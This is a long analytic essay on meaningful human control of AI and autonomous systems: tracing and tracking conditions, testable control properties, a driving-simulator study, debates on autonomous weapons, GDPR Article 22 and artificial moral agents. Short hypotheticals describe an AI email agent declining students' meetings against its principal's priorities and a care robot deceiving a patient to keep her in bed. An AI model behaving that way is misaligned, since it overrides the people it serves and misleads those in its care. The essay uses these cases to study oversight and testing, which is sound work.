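The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. With machines, the earlier choice may be someone else's. Before taking off, a pilot should check that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, so if the systems prevent him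 from acting as he should, through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors.

Tracing requires that the same person understand both what the machine can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a system can fail this test even when each person involved has part of this understanding and nobody means harm. Their example is military, but the same failure could occur in a clinic that uses a robot to check whether patients take their tablets. The programmers know that the robot cannot tell an open lid from a swallowed tablet, but think the nurses are responsible for how it is used. The nurses accept responsibility for the patients, but believe the robot can detect when a tablet has been swallowed. The system fails the test because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

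The tracing condition is still fairly weak, because one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. If an engineer at the manufacturer understands the sensor and accepts responsibility for it, the system passes, even if the nurse who will face the patient's family knows nothing about it. The condition ensures that someone is answerable, but it doesn't prevent people from blaming the wrong person.

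### Whose reasons count

Tracking alone does not specify whose reasons the machine should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that those reasons be human, and allow that a machine under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. If a clinic programmed the care robot to nag patients into taking drugs they did not need, and the robot did so, the clinic would be in control and to blame.

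Veluwenkamp found that "reasons" can mean two things here. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose the nurse believes that the patient has missed her dose and wants the robot to remind her, but the patient has already taken it. The nurse has a motivating reason for the reminder, though there is a normative reason against it. Later researchers mostly wrote as if machines should track people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that machines should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the framework are about normative reasons. An addict, for example, is motivated to take the drug but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

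His argument is convincing as philosophy, but it makes testing harder. A tester can check whether the robot tracks the nurse's intentions by asking her what she wants and watching what it does. But to check whether it tracks normative reasons, the tester must know what the robot ought to do, and even ethicists disagree about that when a patient refuses her tablets.

Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking normative reasons may not reveal who is responsible. Under classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If a reminder would do the most good, the nurse, the designer and the patient's daughter all have the same reason to want it, so a robot that tracks that reason does not track any one of them in particular. Defenders of the framework could reject agent-neutral reasons, but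 they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could instead return to motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the machine behaves as it should.

Baum and colleagues try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility when the system is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long series of actions with little supervision. In their example, an agent handles a professor's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers supervising them one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern.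 She can't approve every message without losing the benefit of the agent, and a monthly review would show her the pattern only after the students had gone without help.

The agent in this example responds well to what the literature calls proximal reasons, such as the full diary, which are close to a single action. It misses distal reasons, such as her commitment to teaching, which are broader and more remote. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down her distal reasons beforehand in a "normative agenda". The agenda would state the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. She would then inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda.

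They answer Veluwenkamp by pointing to roles. The duty to supervise these students belongs to the professor because she is their supervisor, so the reasons in her agenda are hers even if their ultimate justification would apply to anyone. They concede that this answer covers only cases where someone holds such a role. It is also doubtful that tracking explains why the professor is answerable. She is answerable because she holds the post and wrote the agenda, and an investigator would establish both by tracing.

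Whichever side is right, the agenda has the practical advantage that a tester can check whether the agent tracks it. Baum and colleagues say the agent does so only if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. The tester could replay the same week of messages in a closed test environment, once with a line giving priority to students and once without it. If the agent declines, say, 60 per cent of the students' requests in both runs, the line has no effect. The test would need only a stored week of email. It would show whether the agent follows the written agenda, but not whether the professor wrote down everything she cares about.

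### Four properties that engineers could measure

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring tracking and tracing closer to engineering. Their group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers proposed four properties that a system of humans and AI should have and suggested methods for achieving each, but did not set thresholds. The measures below for the arm and the care robot illustrate what a tester could use.

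The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers already use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can function. The moral version covers what the machine ought to do as well as what it can do. For the care robot, the domain might include reminding an adult who has agreed to reminders, and exclude pressing someone to accept treatment they have refused. A tester could stage situations on both sides of the boundary and count how often the robot stays within it or hands over to a nurse. The test would be only as good as the choice of situations, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundary to stay blurred because people disagree about it.

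Humans and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. A driver is in danger if she thinks the car is steering when its software has left the steering to her. At the workbench, a tester could pause the arm at random moments, ask the worker what it will do next, and record how often she is right. The tester could also compare the arm's estimate of where the worker's hand is with its real position. Position is easy to check, but it is much harder to establish that a robot's representation of "refusal" matches a patient's or, in one of the paper's examples, that a hiring program's representation of "creativity" matches an employer's.

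The third property concerns the ability and authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues a rule that can be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should not be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. The supervisor who needs 0.7 seconds to stop an arm that strikes in 0.3 has the responsibility and authority to stop it but not the ability. The paper warns against treating such people as scapegoats. Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so writing the rule in symbols is only shorthand, but a tester can still find violations by staging faults and recording what share of them the worker can correct in time. Ability also declines when people have little to do, so a result from the worker's first week may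 not hold after a year.

Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link requires that anyone making a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link requires that an investigator can readily find the human decisions that led to a given outcome. An auditor could choose fifty of the robot's actions at random and count how many she can trace to a named decision within a day. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. The backward link is probably the easiest of these requirements to test because it depends on records. Testing the forward link requires evidence of what someone understood when they made a decision, which a signature does not prove.

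Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, thinks that researchers have produced too many diverging versions of meaningful human control. He offers general principles and a framework for use in any field. The framework divides a system into components and matches them with the people, organisations and processes that influence them, at different distances from the machine. For a car, these range from the driver to the designers, the regulator and society at large. Other frameworks often include too few people, and Calvert notes that one for weapons includes only the operator.

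Some of the earlier work he reviews produces numerical scores. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed one for the tracing condition in automated driving, based on a model that estimates how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. A regulator could use the score to compare two designs, but someone would still have to decide how high a score is enough. If the score combined everyone's control into one total, a diligent manufacturer's control could offset a driver's lack of it, and a design could score well even though it made the driver a moral crumple zone.

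Calvert's wide view of control can also make the criterion too easy to satisfy. Mary Cummings argues that people make mistakes with automation and that machines outperform them at some tasks, so regulators should certify the machines for those tasks instead of insisting on human control. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised at a distance by the certifier. That fits the definition of tracing, but if a certificate from years ago counts as control, almost any approved machine will pass, and the criterion will add little to the requirement that the machine performs well.

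Calvert also writes that healthcare has no explicit framework of this kind because a human is always clearly in charge of the supporting system. IDx-DR is already an exception, because it makes its diagnostic decision without a clinician.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcycle

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers' behaviour reveals how much control they feel. They recruited 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, from Delft University of Technology. Each drove about 1.4 kilometres of two-lane country road at a time in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The software held the speed at 50 kilometres per hour, and the drivers could not use the pedals. Other traffic moved at 40, so the drivers had to keep pulling into the oncoming lane to overtake.

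After practice runs, each person drove once with full manual steering and then eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel continuously, and the driver could feel which way the software was steering. In traded control, only one of them steered at a time. If the driver applied more than a slight turning force (0.2 newton-metres), the software gave way completely, then gradually took over again once she had eased off for more than a second.

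In every automated drive, the software at some point failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development, might make such errors, and would need them to intervene. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position so that drivers could not learn when to expect the failure.

After each automated drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the four properties, and the other two were about safety and trust. None covered the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes. The researchers also predicted how the five ratings would relate to behaviour, which gave them fifteen hypotheses.

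| What the driver rated | Property | Behaviour expected with a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Ability and authority | Faster reaction to the failure, lower peak force on the wheel, fewer steering reversals, smoother path, more time to spare before a collision | None confirmed; slower reactions went with higher ratings |
| The car understood my intentions | Compatible representations | Less conflict between the driver's and the software's steering, fewer takeovers | Less conflict confirmed |
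| I understood the car | Compatible representations | Less conflict, fewer reversals | None confirmed |
| We were working together | Compatible representations | Less conflict, lower peak force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | None confirmed |
| I felt responsible | Links to a responsible human | More takeovers, greater departure from the software's path | None confirmed |

The one confirmed relation was that drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions (a standardised slope of −0.34, p = 0.001). If no real relation exists, fifteen tests at the usual 5 per cent level will still produce 0.75 false positives on average, so a single significant result could easily be luck. This result is stronger evidence because it would remain significant at a fifteenth of that level (0.0033), unlike the surprising result for reaction time (p = 0.014).

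George and colleagues considered two explanations for that surprise. The first is that drivers who felt in control might have become complacent and reacted late. But drivers rated their control higher and reacted faster under shared control, which counts against this. The second is that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

The comparison favoured shared control, in which drivers reacted faster, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a longer time to collision. The researchers had predicted these four differences and four others that they did not find. Part of the advantage may come from the measurements, because the researchers used different signals in the two modes to detect reactions and takeovers. In an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, drivers also rated shared control higher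 for control, understanding the car and working together.

In written answers after the drives, participants said they felt in control when they could easily override the software, and lost that feeling when force was applied against their intentions. One mentioned being unable to change the speed, which did limit control in every drive.

George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not claim they apply to drivers in general. The participants were few and similar in age and background, and many had little experience of automated cars. People may take more risks in a simulator, where a crash cannot hurt them, and unlike real drivers, the participants had no pedals. The modes were simple versions without the warnings a commercial system might give. The study covered only the driver, leaving out the designers and regulators whose control matters in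 the wider theory. It also used only one or a few questions to measure each complex property.

### Feeling in control and being in control

The study gives good reason not to treat felt control as proof of actual control, as it acknowledges. By its reasoning, a driver with more control should react sooner, but the drivers who reacted later reported more control. The confirmed result also supports this caution, because the software followed a prerecorded path and had no model of the driver's intentions, so people who felt that the car understood them were mistaken. The study concludes that careful tuning of the wheel can create that feeling without any real adaptation. This is useful for designers, but it means that a manufacturer could raise its score on compatible representations without giving the car any representation of the driver.

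Felt control still has some value as evidence. A driver who believes she can't influence the car may not try, and low ratings could help engineers find a stiff wheel or a confusing display. But to show that she has control, a tester must vary what the driver does and see whether the outcome changes. The staged failure suits this test because the car hits the motorcyclist unless someone steers away. The share of drivers who avoid him at each length of warning would be direct evidence of their ability to control the car. In an earlier study of people and robots fighting fires in a computer game, Verhagen and colleagues also concluded that researchers need objective measures alongside people's reports.

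Responsibility is different because the forward link is partly about what a person believes, and asking her is a reasonable way to find out. Drivers in both modes reported feeling highly responsible. George and colleagues suggest that telling them about their responsibility beforehand was enough to produce this, even where the system's limitations may have left them unable to fulfil it. A high rating can therefore show that a driver has accepted responsibility, but not that accepting it was fair. The supervisor at the workbench signed the form, so she might also give herself a ten, even though the arm hit her colleague before she could move.

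## Decisions that should stay with people whatever the machine can do

If a machine decided better than any person could, and someone who understood it was ready to answer for the result, it would satisfy both the outcome criterion and the criterion of meaningful human control. Some people would still refuse to let it make certain decisions, because they think those decisions belong to people. No improvement in the machine could satisfy them, so their criterion works as a prohibition.

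Most of the arguments for keeping some decisions with people, whatever the machine can do, come from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three ethical objections to these weapons. Robots may be unable to draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as telling soldiers from civilians. Nobody may be responsible for the crimes that result. And it may be wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. Engineers might answer the first objection with better sensors and software, and the tracing condition might answer the second, but the third would remain however advanced the technology became.

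### Wrong in itself

In 2013 Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, argued that machines choosing targets and starting attacks are *mala in se*, the legal term for acts that are wrong in themselves and not only because a law forbids them. The just war tradition already puts rape and biological weapons in that class. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's representative at the UN in Geneva, took a similar position in 2014, when he said that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program.

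Wallach's reasons only partly support his conclusion that killing by machine is wrong in itself. He said that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the capacity to weigh civilian deaths against a military aim. But a better machine might learn to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh those deaths, which would remove two of his three objections. His conclusion would then have to rest on the lack of empathy or something like it.

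A common reply is that weapons have long killed without judgement. A pressure mine kills whoever steps on it, and a heat-seeking missile follows whatever is hot enough. If it is wrong in itself to let a mechanism determine who dies, these weapons are as bad as any robot. Defenders of the prohibition can accept that conclusion for anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned by treaty, but few would accept it for a missile that a sailor fires at a warship. They could say instead that a mine decides nothing, because the soldier who laid it decided that whoever stepped there would die.

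Oddly, this answer would bring the mine under the prohibition if engineers fitted it with a sensor that stopped it from exploding under a child. The mine would then be selecting its victims, even though it would kill fewer innocent people than before. The US Department of Defense (2023) avoids this problem by listing devices, and leaves mines out of its directive on autonomous weapons.

### What the prohibition could cost

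The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that keeping these decisions with soldiers could lead to more civilian deaths. In a 2009 book he argued that robots might one day break the laws of war less often than people. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until its target is confirmed. It would not act out of fear or revenge, and it could combine data from many sensors faster than a person. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

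If soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians in some campaign and robots would kill four, anyone who insists on soldiers must justify six more deaths. They can point out that other prohibitions hold even when more people die as a result. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. But that rule protects the patient who would be killed, whereas the six extra dead in Arkin's case are civilians, whom the laws of war exist to protect.

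Arkin was writing about machines that nobody had built, and he later supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet the legal standard. His comparison also leaves out a machine that can block a soldier's shot but can't fire one. If it recognised six of the ten civilians in time, it would prevent the same six deaths, and a person would still decide on every attack. This arrangement fails where a person is too slow to fire in time, as when a ship defends itself against incoming missiles, but those defences mostly shoot at missiles rather than people.

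### The dignity of the person decided about

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different objection in 2013 and developed it in later work. On this view, the machine wrongs the man it kills even if he is a lawful target and would have died anyway. To take a life with due respect, the decision-maker must understand what a life is. A machine detects a shape and a heat signature and applies a rule, so it treats the man much as it would treat a crate. He also has nobody to appeal to.

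A victim's dignity probably does not depend on who decides to kill him. An artillery crew twenty kilometres away does not think about the individual man it kills, and he will never know whether an officer or a program chose the coordinates. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued similarly in 2016 that a victim's dignity depends on what happens to him. If dignity required somebody to consider each victim, most deaths in modern war would already violate it, and autonomous weapons would make little difference.

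Defenders can answer that the crew could have considered the man, whereas nobody can once an army hands the choice to a machine. This difference hardly matters to a man under shellfire, but it matters a great deal to someone the decision-maker can see or hear. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is asking for mercy from whoever is aiming at him. A patient whom a hospital refuses to treat may want to explain why her case is unusual, and she needs a listener who understands the explanation and can change the decision.

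The dignity argument therefore supports a right to be heard by a person better than it supports a general ban on killing by machine at a distance. That right is also easier to test, because an auditor can check whether the patient reached a person before the refusal took effect and whether that person had the authority to reverse it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser asked readers to imagine a racist who joins an army to kill members of a group he hates. The war is just, and he obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. An observer could not tell him from a conscientious soldier, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. Purves and his co-authors think this is because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine has no reasons of its own, which in their view makes it like a soldier who feels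 nothing about killing. They also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, but that argument is about what machines can do.

A guided missile has no reasons either, but the officer who launches it does, and people judge the attack by her reasons. They could judge an attack by a robot the same way if the robot tracks her reasons. Purves and his co-authors can reply that an autonomous weapon makes choices she never made, such as which of twelve men near a truck to shoot. She had a reason to attack the group, but perhaps no reason to shoot the man it chose.

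Even if the argument is right that a machine's decision is worse than a good person's in at least one respect, that may not justify a prohibition, because saving enough lives could outweigh the defect. A villager who had to choose between the racist, who hits only lawful targets, and a kind soldier with poor aim would be sensible to choose the racist.

No behavioural test can settle the argument either, so a regulator who treated it as decisive would have to forbid the delegation outright.

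### Moral decisions outside war

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who works on machine ethics, holds that artificial systems should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, on the road or anywhere else. One of her arguments, drawn from Kant, is that morality can be understood as a practice in which agents give each other reasons and can demand them in return. A machine can't take part in this practice, so handing it a moral decision might violate the practice even if it happened only once.

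Misselhorn is also concerned about settling tragic choices in advance. A driver who swerves to spare a child and hits an old man makes a terrible decision in a second, and people may forgive her. A company that programs every car to do the same has approved such deaths beforehand, and a law that required the program would discriminate by age. Misselhorn compares scoring possible victims by how bad it would be to hit them with defining legitimate targets for a weapon.

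A carmaker can't avoid having some policy on who gets hit in a crash, since even a car that always brakes in a straight line puts whoever is in front of it at risk. A narrower prohibition than banning all such policies would forbid the car to rank people by personal characteristics, as the German ethics commission on automated driving did. A tester could check that in a simulator by changing only a pedestrian's apparent age and seeing whether the car responds differently.

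Misselhorn also considers the worry that people who hand over moral decisions will lose practice in making them. How serious this is depends on how much they hand over, and most people have plenty of other moral decisions to make. She accepts some machines with moral tasks. For example, a care robot could weigh privacy against health risks as its user would, provided that the user can make basic decisions about their own life and has freely accepted the robot.

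### Two ways to build a prohibition

Engineers can turn a ban on delegating a decision into a requirement in two ways. They can remove the machine's ability to take an action, or they can make it pass a whole category of cases to a person.

A later model of the care robot has wheels and an arm for fetching things. The clinic decides that only a person may choose to restrain a patient. If the engineers enforce this by removing the robot's ability to restrain people, a tester can try to make it restrain someone. She can order it to, feed it false sensor readings, disconnect it from the network or have an actor play a confused patient who keeps climbing out of bed. If any attempt succeeds, the robot fails the test. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Taking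 off the arm would give better evidence than any number of attempts, but then the robot couldn't fetch anything.

The engineers have to translate "restrain" into motor commands, and they might choose a rule that the robot must never grip a person.

| What the robot does | Is it restraint? | Does a ban on gripping people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds her wrist to keep her in bed | Yes | Yes |
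| Parks across the doorway until she gives up | Yes | No |
| Raises the bed rail so that she cannot climb out | Yes | No |
| Catches her arm as she falls | No | Yes |
| Picks up her dropped glasses | No | No |

The rule misses two forms of restraint and forbids the robot to break a fall. The engineers can add rules about doorways and bed rails, each with its own test. They can also allow a grip of under three seconds, which would help with falls but would also let the robot pull the patient back into bed. Even a long list of rules will leave things out. For example, the robot might keep her in bed without touching anything by telling her that the doctor had forbidden her to get up.

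If the robot passes cases to a person, nobody has to list movements. The robot calls a nurse whenever a patient seems likely to harm herself and restraint might be an option, and the nurse decides. But the robot must recognise these cases, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a ward has 10,000 situations a month in which a patient moves about, and 100 of them raise a real question of restraint. If the robot recognises 95 per cent of the real cases and ignores 95 per cent of the others, it will call the nurse 590 times, for 95 real cases and 495 false alarms. About one call in six will be real, and the robot will miss five real cases.

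The designers could make it more sensitive. If it then caught 99 of the 100 cases but raised 1,500 false alarms, only about one call in sixteen would be real, and a tired nurse might well start to ignore the calls. The argument now depends on how well the machine recognizes these cases, though it was supposed to hold however well the machine performs. Testing that recognition also requires situations that people have already sorted, and nurses will disagree about some of them.

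The clinic can combine the two methods by giving the robot no way to hold a patient and having it call the nurse. In the cases the robot misses, it will not restrain anybody, but it will not fetch help either, and a confused patient may walk out into the cold. Removing an action prevents the machine from doing one particular wrong, but if nobody else knows about the case, the machine's inaction determines what happens to the patient.

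### Article 22 and the credit score

European data protection law prohibits some fully automated decisions and so leaves them to people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This is close to the right to be heard that the dignity argument supports, though the person may be heard only after the machine has decided.

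In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to avoid the rule by putting a clerk at the end of the process and saying the decision was not "solely" automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied the score and the lender decided.

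The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan almost every time. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

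Following the ruling, an auditor could measure how strongly a lender draws on a score by taking 1,000 applicants with low scores and counting how many the lender refused. If it refused 990, it would appear to be drawing strongly on the score. But a careful clerk working with a very accurate score would also agree with it most of the time. To find out whether the clerk is careful or agrees out of habit, the auditor could plant some files with obviously wrong scores and see whether the clerk notices. The Court set no percentage, so a lender that overruled the score in one case out of ten could not be sure whether it was still drawing strongly on the score.

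In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could more easily use the contract exception, and an applicant's main protection would be her right to ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

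### The weapons talks in late 2026

No treaty yet prohibits machines from deciding to kill. States have discussed the issue for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine states that abstained.

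The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same day, when Russia objected to observers taking part. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead that a group of government experts would develop an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol is still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to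 negotiate one.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two categories of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, ICRC official Cordula Droege described the aim as "red lines", not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

The ICRC proposes banning two categories of autonomous weapon. The first is weapons designed or used to target people directly. Engineers could meet the design part of this ban by removing human figures from what the weapon can select, and testers could then try to make it attack a mannequin. The weapon could still attack a lorry with six people inside, which is why the ICRC's restrictions on other weapons matter. The second category is unpredictable weapons. To test for unpredictability, states would have to agree how often a weapon may do something its operator did not expect, and over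 what range of conditions.

The US directive that leaves out mines requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Flexibility has some merit, since a torpedo and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. But the directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and engineers can't test for a level of judgement that nobody has specified.

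American practice may also be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. On the ten-level scale of automation, this would be a change from a machine that waits for approval to one that acts unless somebody objects. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the 2023 wording may change.

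The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write into law a requirement that the defence department ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the duty harder for a later administration to drop, but no easier to test. An inspector could record how many seconds an officer spends on each target before approving an attack, but would have no figure to compare them with.

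## Asking for moral competence in the machine

The American directive leaves moral judgement to commanders and operators. Under the remaining criterion, people may delegate a decision that raises moral questions only if the machine itself can tell right from wrong in the situations it will meet.

A care robot would need moral competence when a patient refuses her medication. Telling the nurse goes against the patient's wishes, but she may come to harm if the robot says nothing. A machine that can weigh a patient's wishes against the risk of harm is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, and much of the literature calls it an artificial moral agent.

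### Do machines need morals?

In Scientific American, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that designers can hardly anticipate every decision a robot might face. Designers could forbid a robot to do anything that might raise an ethical concern, but it could not then do many useful things. The Andersons therefore want robots to apply ethical principles to new situations. A robot could also cite those principles to justify its behaviour when asked.

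Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen similarly expected machines to need "ethical subroutines" as they grew more sophisticated. They called artificial moral agents necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz went further and wrote that building morally competent robots is the only way to minimise harm to humans.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected these arguments and several others in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). Their main objection is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on this estimate, but the human operator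 makes the decision.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary engineering can deal with the danger. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves its designers can't predict, but it can't hurt anyone with them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and that morals will make people trust them. They would halt the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills while academics study the issues.

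Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster needs no morals, but they think some machines do. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough: when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when the machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. Even in these cases, they think a machine needs moral skills only if leaving the judgement to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A self-driving car in the last second before a crash meets that condition, but Corti does not.

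The condition is harder to apply to the care robot. A nurse may be available, but the patient does not want the robot to call her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the clinic should set a fixed rule beforehand, such as calling the nurse after two refusals. That rule would be easy to test, but the robot would respond to a refused vitamin pill the same way as to a refused blood thinner. Once the clinic adds exceptions for different drugs and patients, it is writing down much the same considerations that an artificial moral agent would use.

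The two sides also disagree about a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner, to show how hard it is to say in advance what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol lock is hardly better, because it cannot take the violence into account. But a car with moral skills would still have to find out whether she was in danger, and any drunk driver could claim to be in danger too.

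Formosa and Ryan make the stronger general argument, because a few machines do have to make choices that safety engineering can't remove. A regulator who agrees with them still needs a way to test whether a particular machine has the skills for its job.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested in 2000 that the judge could restrict the conversation to morality. The judge would not have to choose between ethical theories, because the test compares the machine only with people.

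A machine could fail this test by behaving too well. Suppose judges read 100 pairs of answers, each with one from a nurse and one from the robot, and correctly identify the robot 80 times because it never loses patience. The robot would fail. To avoid this problem, Allen and his co-authors described a comparative version, in which the judges say which answer is less moral. If they choose the nurse's answer 80 times, the robot passes.

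Both versions still take human conduct as the standard. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argued that imitation is a poor basis for evaluating a machine. A robot might pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning as badly as people sometimes do, and it might match people while doing worse than it could. For example, a tired nurse may tell a confused patient that a tablet is a sweet. A robot that learned from nurses could do the same, and judges who saw only its conversation about honesty would have no reason to suspect it.

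### Learning a principle from judged cases

The Andersons replaced the ordinary person in the comparison with an ethicist. Their program GenEth learns a principle from particular cases that ethicists have judged. It is meant to solve a problem for any theory with several duties, none of which always comes first. According to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now, people may have no intuition about which duty should take priority, and they tend to stress whichever one lets them do what they want.

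In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson worked through a care robot's dilemma. A patient has not agreed to take her medicine, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as her nurse. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies a duty (a positive number) or violates it (a negative one). If notifying the nurse prevents harm, it scores +1 on avoiding harm, and staying silent scores −1. The program subtracts the second score from the first, giving a difference of 2 in favour of notifying. The table shows these differences, assuming that the duty to maintain interaction is not involved when the patient answers.

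| Case | Avoid harm | Provide benefit | Respect autonomy | Maintain interaction | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will harm her, and she refuses it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The dose would make her slightly more comfortable, and she refuses it | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Do not notify |
| The dose would remove debilitating symptoms, and she refuses it | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
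| The dose would bring a small benefit, and she doesn't respond at all | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Notify |

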